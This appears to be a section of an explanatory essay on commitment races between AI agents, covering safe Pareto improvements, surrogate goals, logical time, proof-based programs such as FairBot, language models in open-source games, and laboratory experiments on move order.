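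Both players secretly write "dare" or "swerve". If A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", B swerves on the road and A pays B 3, leaving A with 5 and B with 3. If both write "dare", they choose at random between both daring and both swerving on the road, with odds that make the average payoff −2. The other results work similarly.

| What they choose | Payoffs on the road (A, B) | Payoffs on paper (A, B) |
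|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff on paper is 2.5 plus half the payoff on the road. This rescaling doesn't change which choices are best, so the two games have the same equilibria. For example, in the equilibrium where both players randomize, each dares one time in six in either game. Whatever the players would have done on the road, both do at least as well by doing it on paper.

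In ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, payments may not be enough. If every outcome except a crash has the same total payoff, say 6, any payment that helps one player hurts the other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by involving an outside bettor. The players promise to pay the bettor 24 instead of crashing whenever both write "dare", which leaves them as badly off as a crash would. If the bettor expects each to write "dare" one time in six, this promise is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, to the bettor, and the players share whatever the bettor pays for it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, with a suitable bettor, such improvements exist in almost every game in which the players' interests aren't completely opposed.

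They also tested several kinds of SPI on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Adding payments to token games made improvements substantially more common and larger than earlier methods did. But it also tended to make agreeing on which improvement to adopt harder for the players, since payments can shift gains from one player to the other.

These results assume that players ignore actions that are always worse than some alternative, play games with the same structure in the same way, and can make a joint, binding commitment before they play. In the scheme with a bettor, the players must not make any other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by committing to strategies that make a crash more likely. The players have to agree on the token game before either has thrown away a real steering wheel, but they can decide later whether to dare.

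### Would each agent accept a softer clash?

An improvement that would help everyone is of little use if each agent expects to do better by opting out. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask when agents would choose to take part. They use a program game, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting.

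In their example, two AI assistants must agree on one of three meeting times. The first time is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they don't agree, both get nothing. Suppose each player thinks the other has probably submitted a program that gives way to anyone who always insists on their own favourite time. Given that belief, it is sensible for each to submit a program that always insists. They then fail to agree, even though they can read each other's programs.

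DiGiovanni and colleagues add renegotiation. A renegotiation program has a default way of playing and checks whether the other program can renegotiate too. If both can and their defaults would clash, each proposes an outcome that is better for both, and they adopt it if their proposals match. Otherwise, each follows its default. In the example, the programs could insist on different times by default and then settle on the third time, which gives each player 1.

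Players might still disagree about which improvement to choose. To reduce this problem, each program can announce a set of outcomes that it would accept instead of a clash, and the set can depend on the other player's program. If the sets overlap, the programs pick an efficient outcome from the overlap, meaning one that they couldn't improve for one player without hurting the other.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player can expect to do at least as well by accepting a particular minimum payoff as by refusing it. This minimum is the least that player would get in any efficient outcome. If both accept, each is guaranteed at least its minimum. Offering it doesn't reward aggression, because it gives an aggressive opponent no more than complete surrender would have. The guarantee can't be higher, because there are always beliefs that would lead players to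 renegotiate no further.

The value of this guarantee depends on the game. In the Chicken game where swerving alone is worth 2 and a crash is worth 0, it gives each driver 2 instead of the crash payoff of 0. In the demand game it is worth nothing, because a split of $10 and $0 is efficient and each player already gets $0 in a clash. The guarantee is most valuable when fighting would be worse than surrendering, as in a devastating war.

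The proof assumes that players submit their programs simultaneously and can read each other's code exactly. It also assumes that each player is certain the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, and that each will accept extra outcomes when it expects to lose nothing by doing so. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a less technical post explaining the result, argues that agents that are transparent enough to each other have individual incentives to avoid catastrophic failures. A July 2026 update to the post weakened some of its claims about how plausible the assumptions are.

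### Softer clashes may encourage larger demands

In the simple model of the race, each player either commits to $9 or waits. Each commits 80% of the time and expects $1.80. Suppose a clash instead gave each player $1, the same as yielding to a demand for $9. If the players still committed 80% of the time, each would expect $2.44.

But if *q* is the probability that the other player commits, committing would now pay 9 − 8*q* on average and waiting 5 − 4*q*, which is less for any *q* below 1. Each player would therefore commit every time, and both would end up with $1, less than they expected without the safeguard. The safeguard is still an improvement for any given pair of choices, but it changes which choices the players make. Insurers face a similar problem, called moral hazard, when people take more risks because they are insured.

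DiGiovanni notes that agents may refuse an SPI if they expect it to encourage higher demands, and describes two conditions that could reassure them. Participation independence means that an agent demands the same amount whether or not the other agent takes part. Foreknowledge independence means that it demands the same amount as it would have if it had known beforehand that the other wouldn't take part. For example, an agent meets only the first condition if it demands 60% whether or not the other takes part, but would have demanded 50% if it had known beforehand that the other would refuse.

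In the model, each player commits without seeing whether the other has accepted the safeguard, so the players satisfy participation independence. But they violate foreknowledge independence, because they commit more often when they expect a softer clash. In logical time, foreknowledge independence would require that an agent's demand not depend on predicting that its opponent will accept the safeguard. That may be difficult for an agent that predicts others well.

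DiGiovanni doesn't yet know exactly how agents should define these conditions, or whether they need the stronger one. A related flaw in the 2024 paper's most detailed procedure is that it offers the fallback to any agent willing to renegotiate, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining more aggressively. DiGiovanni expects that making the offer conditional would fix this, but hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

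### What an SPI still has to settle early

Assuming that agents commit simultaneously leaves out much of what makes commitment a race. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't need this assumption, but wants to check this more carefully. An agent may hope to influence others by announcing its commitment first. More speculatively, AIs might respond to the beliefs and decision theory that led to a commitment as well as to the commitment itself.

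Agents may also need to verify what others would have done in different circumstances. To be sure that B hasn't raised its demand because of an SPI, A has to know what B would have demanded without one. In the 2024 proof, players can do this because they can read each other's programs. DiGiovanni wants to find out whether surrogate goals could work with less information, since a counterpart might only need to verify that an AI has acquired the new goal and fully controls the bargaining.

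Another open question is why agents should expect that opponents who reject an SPI won't treat agents that accept it more harshly. A later post, listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page and dated 2026, covers three obstacles that might lead agents to opt out: the incentive to make higher demands, signalling aggressiveness, and disagreement over which SPI to use. The centre, where DiGiovanni works, studies how to prevent worst-case outcomes from advanced AI. Its *Summer Update 2026* reports progress on the theory and on testing whether current AI models make commitments that would unwisely rule out SPIs, but says the team's very limited capacity is holding the work back.

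Agents that use an SPI can decide later what to demand, but they may have to adopt the SPI early. Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands first expects threats to target a surrogate goal it doesn't yet care about, so it has less reason to keep its demands low. If it adopts the surrogate goal first, it already cares about that goal when it chooses its demands.

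Developers could also rule out an SPI by accident. In DiGiovanni's example, they forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult humans, but the developers would have to think of this in advance.

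## Whether agents that predict each other have an order of moves

A commitment race has a winner only if one agent's choice comes before the other's in reasoning. When B ran A's program on Monday and found that A would name $9 on Friday, the order was clear, because A's program never ran B's. If it had, B would have been simulating A simulating B, and so on, and neither program would ever have named a number. Agents that predict each other need a way to stop this regress, and the method they use determines whether either of them is logically first.

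*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, a post from January 2024, lists four ways information can flow between the decisions of two agents, A and B: neither decision depends on the other, A's depends on B's, B's depends on A's, or each depends on the other, which the post calls a time loop. A race in logical time requires the dependence to run in only one direction.

Demski suggests that ordinary game theory already relies on loops, since in a Nash equilibrium each player's choice is a best response to the other's. But neither player has to learn the other's choice before making its own, as noted in the 2024 post. Programs that can read each other's code, however, may base their choices on each other's, so a real loop can arise.

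### Order by length of proof

Demski has sketched several models of logical time. In the simplest, a machine lists every theorem of some logic, starting with those that have the shortest proofs, and a fact's place in the list is its place in logical time. If the shortest proof that A will name $9 takes a thousand lines, and the shortest proof that B will name $1 takes two thousand because it includes the first proof, then A is logically first. An agent weighing its options can treat everything earlier in the list as settled and consider how its choice would change the rest.

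In this model, any two provable decisions have an order unless their proofs are equally long. But the order depends on the axioms. A predictor with a stronger logic can find shorter proofs, so it may work out what an agent will do long before the agent finishes reasoning. From the agent's point of view, the prediction has a short proof and comes early, so the agent concludes that it can't affect the prediction. An outsider can see that the prediction depends on the agent's choice, and that agents who act as if they controlled the prediction would do better. The powerful agent in the "agent simulates predictor" problem makes this mistake when it takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

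Demski describes such cases as having two dimensions of logical time. The agent is later in one because it can search longer proofs, and the predictor is later in the other because it has stronger axioms. Neither is first overall, so naming the winner of a race between them would require a rule for weighing proof length against axiom strength.

### Order by length of run

A logical inductor eventually learns to forecast what stronger logics would prove, so Demski treats logical strength and computing time as more or less the same thing. That leaves a single dimension, which is how long the inductor runs.

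An inductor early in its run can forecast an agent that reasons for much longer, if the agent eventually settles into a reliable pattern. But only running the agent's whole computation would make the forecast certain, so the agent's own reasoning always adds a little information. According to Demski, this breaks the loop of mutual prediction, because the agent comes later than the forecast, however reliable the forecast is. People tend to forget that predicting with a stronger logic carries a comparable risk, since the extra axioms might be inconsistent.

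Breaking the loop in this way doesn't determine which agent yields. A best-responder can yield to an uncertain forecast, and each agent can forecast the other. After a thousand steps, A may have a good forecast of what B will do after a million, and B may have an equally good forecast of A. Each agent's early state comes before the other's late state, so the number of steps puts the agents' states in order without putting either agent first.

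Demski reports that agents using logical induction to make decisions converge, more or less, to correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, players act as if following a common signal, such as a traffic light, and none gains by ignoring it. In Chicken, the light could favour each driver half the time, which would give them 4.5 each on average. But a light that always favoured A would also qualify, so the result doesn't determine which driver swerves.

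### One game as many

Demski's main claim about logical time is that it turns a game played once into a repeated game. To predict the outcome, an agent looks at similar games small enough to work through, including the same game between versions of the players that have had less time to think. The agent comes logically after those games, so it can respond to them. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, it could follow tit-for-tat, cooperating if its opponent cooperated in the smaller games.

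This helps explain how strangers might cooperate, but it makes their behaviour harder to predict, because the folk theorem implies that many different arrangements can be stable. Suppose two players repeat the demand game, with a 90% chance after each round that there will be another. Each names $2, which leaves $6 unclaimed, and each will name $10 forever if the other ever asks for more. A player that sticks to $2 expects $20 in total, while one that switches to $8 gets $8 once and nothing afterwards. Neither player loses anything by carrying out the punishment, because once both are naming $10, neither can gain by naming less. This wasteful arrangement is therefore stable, and similar threats can sustain $5 each, or $9 and $1.

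If logical time turns the demand game into a repeated game, good reasoning could lead to almost any division. The prisoner's dilemma has the same problem, since nearly constant defection remains possible alongside tit-for-tat.

Demski, drawing on work by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham and colleagues, says the difficulty arises because a player's behaviour both responds to its opponent and teaches it. A learner in Chicken might discover that always going straight teaches the other driver to swerve. If both try this, their earlier versions keep crashing, and the theory doesn't determine which of them relents. Repeating the repeated game doesn't help, because the result is just a longer repeated game. Demski also notes that agents based on logical induction don't exploit the repetition by default. They consider only the payoff from their one decision, which can lower even that payoff.

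The link with repeated games has been proved for one family of programs. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates with some small probability, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies what it does. Two such programs simulate each other until one simulated copy cooperates without running its opponent, and then every copy above it cooperates too. If the probability is 5%, each player's actual decision rests on an average of 19 nested simulations. When A's program runs, the copy at the bottom is A's about 51% of the time and B's about 49%. This process has a first move, but a simulated copy makes it, and chance determines whose copy that is.

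*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes such programs as taking turns in a "mental repeated game". With three players, the order of these turns can become unclear. Suppose player 1 simulates one opponent at random and sees player 2 defect. Player 2 may have defected first, or may only be punishing player 3 for defecting in a deeper simulation, so player 1 doesn't know whom to punish. The paper solves this by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which lets each program simulate all the players at every earlier turn. But the folk theorem then holds again, so the programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than it could secure if the others were trying to minimize its payoff.

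### Cooperating on proof, with neither first

Agents that simulate each other avoid an infinite regress by sometimes acting without running the simulation, while programs that search for proofs about each other can avoid it even if both always run the search.

An older method avoids prediction. CliqueBot, which Moshe Tennenholtz used in his 2004 paper on program games, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, but changing a single character in one makes both defect. FairBot, which is less fragile, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and defects otherwise. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that two FairBots seem to face an infinite regress, since each one's move depends on what it can prove about the other's.

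They nevertheless cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

1. If S had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make S true.
2. This follows from the programs' code, so the logic in which they search can itself prove that if S has a proof, then S is true.
3. Löb's theorem says that whenever a logic can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement. So S has a proof.
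4. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

Real programs can only search for proofs up to some maximum length. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell showed in 2022 that the argument still works if the maximum is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) derives the result in a fully specified logic, with a computer-checked proof. FairBot, called DupocBot in that paper, can't be exploited, because it cooperates only when it has proved that the other program will.

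When two FairBots play each other, neither is logically first, so mutual prediction does not have to put one agent ahead of the other. Each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's, and the same short argument establishes both choices at once.

### Several stable loops

The FairBots cooperate partly because they look for a proof that their opponent will cooperate. The 2024 post on strategic time describes a reversed version, RaifBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Two RaifBots defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The post concludes that a program for predicting other programs needs a ranked list of acceptable results, because several predictions may be self-fulfilling.

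FairBot does better than RaifBot when the two meet. Critch, Dennis and Russell had left this pairing as an open problem, which Duclaux and colleagues solved with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into another of the same length. The two programs must therefore do opposite things, because if both cooperated, the swap would imply that both defected, and vice versa. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and RaifBot cooperates, even though neither moves first and both search equally far for proofs.

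The same methods apply to Chicken, because these programs don't refer to payoffs. A best-responder needs a default action for when it finds no proof, which can be either swerving or going straight. A cautious driver goes straight if it proves that the other will swerve, and otherwise swerves. A bold driver swerves if it proves that the other will go straight, and otherwise goes straight. If the drivers can search through long enough proofs, they get the following payoffs.

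| | B is cautious | B is bold |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 6, 6 | 7, 2 |
| **A is bold** | 2, 7 | 0, 0 |

Two cautious drivers both swerve. If either could prove that the other would swerve, both would go straight and the proof would be wrong, so no such proof exists. Two bold drivers crash for the corresponding reason. When a cautious driver meets a bold one, the statement "the cautious driver goes straight and the bold one swerves" is self-fulfilling, so both prove it and the cautious driver gets 7. The drivers' defaults decide the outcome in every pairing, and neither driver chooses first in any of them.

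The moves do have an order when one driver's choice doesn't depend on the other's. A driver that always goes straight gets 7 against either kind of best-responder. It is logically first by definition, because its choice is fixed and the other driver responds to it. Being first therefore depends on how a program works and doesn't require it to have reasoned earlier. In Kokotajlo's commitment race, agents compete to become such a program.

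Agents that can read each other's code still face the equilibria that make early commitment tempting. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if a pair of definite actions is an equilibrium of the original game, then a pair of programs that always take those actions is an equilibrium of the program game. Chicken therefore keeps both equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. It also gains one in which each driver swerves if there is proof that the other will swerve, and goes straight otherwise. Mutual defection also survives in the prisoner's dilemma, but both players there prefer mutual cooperation to it, whereas in Chicken A and B each prefer a different outcome.

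The demand game has even more loops that are stable. Suppose A's program names $6 if it can prove that B's will name $4, and otherwise names $10. B's program names $4 if it can prove that A's will name $6, and otherwise names $10. By Löb's theorem, the programs name $6 and $4, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Programs of the same kind could settle on $5 each, or on $9 and $1. But if A's program tries to prove a 6–4 split and B's tries to prove an equal one, both proofs fail, both programs name $10, and both players get nothing, even though each program has read the other's code.

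Each player still has to choose a program, and if one player can predict the other's choice, the race could start again over which program to submit.

Most agents will also know less about each other than these programs do. Duclaux and colleagues study partial transparency, in which a program gets only a probability distribution over what its opponent might be. They show that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes with definite actions are those of the original game. This matters for whether predictions can replace observed commitments, because if A can replace a program that goes straight with one that swerves while B's information stays the same, B isn't responding to A's actual choice. The lopsided outcomes of Chicken remain stable at every level of transparency.

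### Language models reading each other's strategies

Proof-based programs are hard to use in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's source code, the top three entries ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models offer another way to predict a program, by reading its code and judging what it will do.

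Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models predict a program's behaviour from its code. They took 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model they tried, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The task involves prediction in only one direction, because the opponent's behaviour is fixed.

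Copies of another model, Kimi K2, then wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, and before each new stage the models could see the program their opponent had used in the last one. The programs could also read each other while running, but they did this much less after the first stage. Yet in the later stages, a second model acting as judge classed only 9.9% of the new programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. The models had mostly stopped writing programs that analysed the opponent's current program and were responding to its previous one instead. This gives the moves an ordinary clock order, which avoids the loop of mutual prediction but doesn't resolve it.

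In Glass's game, some outcomes depend entirely on a loop in which each player's choice depends on the other's. Players submit strategies in plain English, and a language model reads both and decides whether the first player shares a sum of money with the second or keeps it all. One strategy, Mirror, shares if and only if the other player would share with it. When both players use Mirror, sharing and keeping the money are both consistent with their strategies, and step-by-step reasoning can't settle which happens. The judging model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose sharing. Two other models judged all 81 pairings again and gave the same result on 79 and 78 of them, including this one. Mirror had the highest score of the nine strategies.

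Glass attributes this choice to the judge and not to the strategies, which is fair because the judge does the same job as the list of preferred results in the 2024 post. The choice was also easy, because sharing is better for both players over the two roles. Neither study used Chicken or the demand game, where a judge choosing between stable loops would decide who gets the larger share.

### People who move first without being seen

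Experiments with people can separate moving earlier from having one's move known, which usually go together. In standard game theory, the order of unseen moves doesn't matter, but the economist Colin Camerer suggested that people who know someone has already moved might act much as if they had seen the move. Economists call this virtual observability.

The result most favourable to the idea comes from a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and others, in which two players wanted to make matching choices but each preferred a different match. When they moved simultaneously, they behaved as if choosing at random. When one moved first and the other couldn't see the move, pairs tended to settle on the match that the first mover preferred. The game is quite close to Chicken, and the result suggests that clock order can help select an equilibrium. But the players may simply have used what they were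 told about who went first as a way to choose between the two matches.

Weber, Camerer and Knez (1996), in *Timing and virtual observability in ultimatum bargaining and "weak link" coordination games*, found that the order of unseen moves affected both kinds of game, "but only weakly". In the weak-link game, three players each choose an effort from 1 to 7, and any effort above the group's lowest is wasted. All of them do best if everyone chooses 7, but if one player chooses 1, the others would do better to choose 1 too. Effort averaged about one level higher when the players moved in sequence than when they moved at the same time.

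Li (2007), in *Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?*, reproduced this difference with groups that stayed together for ten rounds. Players learned the results of each round, so the first mover could choose high effort early on to encourage the others later. Li then changed the groups at random after every round, but players still moved in sequence without seeing earlier moves. Average effort started at 3.3 and fell to about 1.2. This version had only nine players and no simultaneous-move comparison. In a simpler two-player game with 42 people and random rematching, players took the safer, less rewarding option 79% of the time when they moved in sequence and 77% when they moved simultaneously. Li attributes the apparent effect of order to repeated play, and this explanation seems likely to be right for these games.

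In a more recent experiment, Capra, Holt and Lin (2025), in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, had 108 people play the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each claim an amount from 4 to 8. Both receive the lower claim, with a bonus of 1 for whoever made it and a penalty of 1 for the other player. Since each gains by slightly undercutting the other, the only equilibrium is for both to claim 4. First movers claimed less than second movers, 5.57 against 6.14 on average, and 37% of them chose 4, compared with 15% of second movers and 26% of people who moved simultaneously. The direction of this effect was unexpected, because a first mover who expected the second to see and undercut any claim should ask for 8.

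Capra and colleagues suggest that going first made people think harder about the game. In a second game, which involved trust, the order of moves made no detectable difference. Investors put in 1.94 units on average when they moved first and 1.98 when they moved second.

The experiment closest to the commitment race was run in Copenhagen in 2006. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, had 254 people play the demand game for 100 points over 15 rounds, with a new random partner each time. Player A always made a demand before player B did. In three versions of the game, B could choose whether to see A's demand. In two of these, B chose before A made the demand, and A knew B's choice in only one of them. In the third, B chose after A had made the demand.

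| When B chose whether to look | B players who chose not to | Average points when B didn't look (A, B) | Average points when B looked (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before A's demand, and A was told | 70.7% | 46.1, 46.3 | 45.9, 31.2 |
| Before A's demand, but A wasn't told | 18.2% | 23.8, 21.4 | 46.6, 33.7 |
| After A's demand | 11.2% | 28.3, 25.9 | 46.3, 34.6 |

Declining to look helped B only when A knew about it. A and B then each asked for exactly 50 points about 90% of the time. When A didn't know, A kept asking for about 60 while a B who hadn't looked asked for about 49, so they often got nothing. The last two rows differ only in clock order. Poulsen and Roos found no lasting difference between them in how often B looked, only weak evidence of one in the early rounds.

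Even with A watching, fewer than 40% of B players initially declined to look at A's move, but over 85% declined by the end. In *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, an earlier paper on the same data, Poulsen (2008) interpreted the slow start as a bias towards thinking that information is always good. People had to lose money before they learned that knowing the other player's move could hurt them.

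People also did not reward the first mover as best-responders would. In a fourth version, B always saw the demand. A best-responding B would accept even a single point, but when A demanded 65, 70, 75 or 80 points, B asked for too much about 22%, 32%, 35% and 70% of the time, leaving both with nothing. Yudkowsky's policy, with 50 as the fair share, would refuse slightly more than 23%, 29%, 33% and 38% of the time. The players' first three rates are close to the policy's, though nobody told them about any such policy. First movers in this version averaged 48.9 points, only a little more than the 46.1 that A players earned when B had openly declined to look.

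These experiments support the view that what players know matters more than when they move, but they can't settle whether agents that simulate each other have an order of moves. In the laboratory, players who couldn't see the other's choice didn't know it and could only guess what people generally do. In Copenhagen, the software also hid A's demand from B and told A that it had done so. A program with a copy of A's code could work out the demand without being shown it, and A couldn't easily tell whether it had.

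## Whether more computation helps or hurts the agent

If an agent can't easily show that it hasn't simulated its opponent, it might do better with a slower computer. Yudkowsky and Dai disagreed about this in August 2009, in a LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory.

### Can an agent just use less?

Yudkowsky agreed that moving logically second seemed to be a disadvantage. In Chicken, it lets the other driver win by throwing out the steering wheel. But an agent with more computing power can always use less of it, and an agent with more knowledge can always follow the strategy it would have followed with less. A rational agent should therefore never regret having either. If a decision theory made an agent wish for a slower computer, Yudkowsky would take this as a sign that the agent would also want to replace the theory.

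Dai gave two reasons why choosing to use less computing power might not help an agent. If the opponent reasons in the same way, its choice may be correlated with the agent's, so neither gains an advantage. And an opponent too weak to simulate the agent can't check that the agent is really using less, so it may not believe the agent is doing so. An agent that simply lacks the power, and whose opponent knows this, has neither problem and seems to get the advantage of moving first automatically.

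Ten years later, in a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Dai noticed that the first of these reasons might offer a way out of the race to think as little as possible. In the race model with $9 demands, two players whose choices always matched would get $0 each if they demanded $9 and $5 each if they waited, so both would wait. But Dai thought it would be "a really hairy thing" to have to use such reasoning to decide how long an AI should think.

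Yudkowsky regarded computing power as a distraction. His theory needs very little of it on simple problems, because an agent that imagines its opponent simulating it can avoid an infinite regress. The agent replaces the opponent's simulation with an assumed choice of its own and works out how the opponent would respond. An agent too weak to do this can't use the theory at all. In Yudkowsky's view, the agents are contesting whose choice depends on whose, and running out of computing power first doesn't settle that.

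Dai asked why Yudkowsky's theory leads to "stupid winners", like the human who gets $9 from a superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had shown to his satisfaction that it does. He said a central intuition behind his theory was that more computing power, knowledge or self-control shouldn't harm a rational agent. He wanted a decision theory to meet this requirement but hadn't yet shown that one could.

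### Games in which it pays to move second

Yudkowsky asked for games in which moving second is an advantage, and others in the discussion found several, including rock-paper-scissors. In war, a commander who knows the enemy's plan has an advantage if the enemy doesn't know the commander's. When a buyer and a seller are both unsure what something is worth, each may prefer the other to name a price first. In practice, the side that knows more or has more at stake often goes first, and this is usually the seller.

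Yudkowsky suggested that even in rock-paper-scissors, the player who moves logically first could win. That player would fix a rule, such as playing rock if the other plays scissors, and then simulate the other to find out which throw to make. The reply was that the opponent could base its throw on more digits of pi than the first player could compute, which would make the rule useless. So the benefit of such a rule depends on how well a player can simulate its opponent.

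The discussion also covered a tournament between programs that can read each other's code. Each program has 100 million steps to choose a throw and can't generate random numbers. One proposed solution was for each program to take a number its programmer had picked at random, apply a standard cryptographic function to it repeatedly until time had almost run out, and base its throw on the result. There is probably no shortcut to that result, so an opponent with the same number of steps can't work it out in time to respond. Each program uses as much computation as it can to be unpredictable, whereas a stubborn driver in Chicken wants to be easy to predict.

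### A faster computer that costs its owner

Seeman's *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (2013) gives an example in which having a better computer makes a player worse off. Two players are each asked to factor the same very large number, with the payoffs of a Chicken game. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

| | Player 2 factors | Player 2 doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 factors** | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| **Player 1 doesn't** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

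Player 2 has a quantum computer that can factor the number, while player 1 has an ordinary computer that can't. Player 2 therefore has to factor the number, and player 1 gets 3. If player 1 is given a quantum computer too, this outcome is still an equilibrium, but there are two more. In one, player 1 factors and player 2 doesn't. In the other, each player factors with probability 11/13. Player 1 gets only 1 in both, so the new computer can't raise player 1's payoff and may lower it. Seeman compares the worst equilibrium before and after such a change and concludes that player 1 would turn the computer down.

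In this example, player 1's inability to do the work protects it, just as the human playing against a superintelligence benefits from being unable to predict it. In both cases, the stronger player would like to rely on a response that the weaker player can't give.

Seeman also describes two students who share the credit for a ten-question assignment. Each gets a point for every question that either of them solves. The first student loses 0.1 points in effort for each question they solve. The second loses the same for each of the first seven, but 1.1 for each of the last three, so will never solve those. The first student does better by solving all ten alone than by leaving the second to solve seven, so the second does nothing and gets 10 points. If the second student became as able as the first, there would also be an equilibrium in which the second did all the work and got 9 points.

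Seeman proves that in a two-player game whose payoffs always add up to the same total, a player whose payoffs improve for every combination of moves gets at least as much in equilibrium as before. The opponent was already keeping that player's payoff as low as it could, so it can't respond to the improvement by doing more harm.

Yudkowsky's argument also holds if nobody else knows about the improvement. Seeman cites a result by the game theorist Abraham Neyman that new information can't lower a player's equilibrium payoff when the other players don't know that the player has it, because they go on as before and the player can ignore what it has learned. But if the others find out, they may change their behaviour, and the player can't undo this by ignoring the information.

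### The tyranny of the weak

*Bounded versus unbounded rationality* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) studies a game that a weak player and a strong player repeat indefinitely. The weak player has to use a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the current state and the opponent's move determine the next state. The automaton must be connected, meaning its opponent can steer it from any state to any other. The strong player has no computational limits, and both players care about their long-run average payoff.

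Gilboa and Samet proved that the strong player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other strategy against every automaton it might face. Roughly, the strong player experiments until it knows how the automaton behaves, then repeats the sequence of moves with the highest average payoff. The experiments don't affect its long-run average payoff, and because the automaton is connected, the strong player can recover from any early mistake.

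This makes the strong player predictable, and whoever chooses the automaton can exploit that predictability. Gilboa and Samet call this "blackmail". In Chicken with the payoffs given at the start, the simplest automaton has one state and always goes straight. The strong player discovers that its moves don't affect what the automaton does, so from then on it swerves. It averages 2 per round and the automaton averages 7, although each would have got 6 if both had always swerved.

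An automaton can do something similar in the prisoner's dilemma, where committing to a single move in advance gains nothing. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. A four-state automaton alternates between cooperating and defecting as long as its opponent cooperates. If the opponent defects, the automaton defects until the opponent has cooperated three times in a row. A strong player that always cooperates averages 1.5. If it defects whenever the automaton cooperates, it gets 4 and then 0 for three rounds, an average of 1, the same as it would get by always defecting. So it always cooperates, and the automaton averages 3.5.

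This kind of blackmail is impossible when one player's gain is the other's loss. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* also shows that in a repeated zero-sum game, the strong player can hold any finite automaton to its security level, which is the most it can guarantee itself whatever its opponent does. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the strong player wins 1 from the automaton if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If the automaton keeps showing heads, heads, tails, the strong player soon learns the pattern and then wins every round. Learning a more complicated automaton's pattern would take longer, but the result would be the same. The automaton's security level is −1 because it can't randomise, whereas a player that tossed its coin could guarantee an average of 0.

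The result about blackmail depends on what "dominant" means. A dominant strategy is the best response to each automaton when that automaton is treated as fixed, which resembles the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But a weak player that can foresee the strong player's strategy will choose its automaton accordingly. In Chicken, the strong player could follow Yudkowsky's policy and swerve at random in just under six rounds out of seven. An automaton that always went straight would then average just under 6, slightly less than from mutual swerving. The strong player would average about 1.71 against that automaton, compared with 2 from always swerving, but the weak player would no longer have a reason to choose it. The weak player's advantage therefore comes from the strong player's habit of best-responding, and the strong player can drop that habit even though extra computation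 makes it better at best-responding.

### When the weaker player is a little stronger

In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang extended Gilboa and Samet's theorem to other kinds of weak player. If the automaton doesn't have to be connected, it can be "vengeful" and punish a single early move forever. The strong player can't know which move to avoid, so no strategy can be best from the first round. But Fortnow and Whang show that the strong player still has an "eventually dominant" strategy, which does at least as well as any other that begins with the same moves.

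However, finding the best response can take a very long time. In the prisoner's dilemma, an automaton can work like a combination lock, defecting until its opponent has played a particular sequence of moves. Fortnow and Whang show that whatever the strong player does, some automaton of this kind with *n* states will defect for the first 2^(*n*−1) rounds, which is more than a billion rounds for 31 states. In matching pennies, the number of rounds needed to learn an automaton grows much more slowly with its size. This is because an automaton can reward and punish its opponent in the prisoner's dilemma but not in matching pennies, where the best available payoff is always 1.

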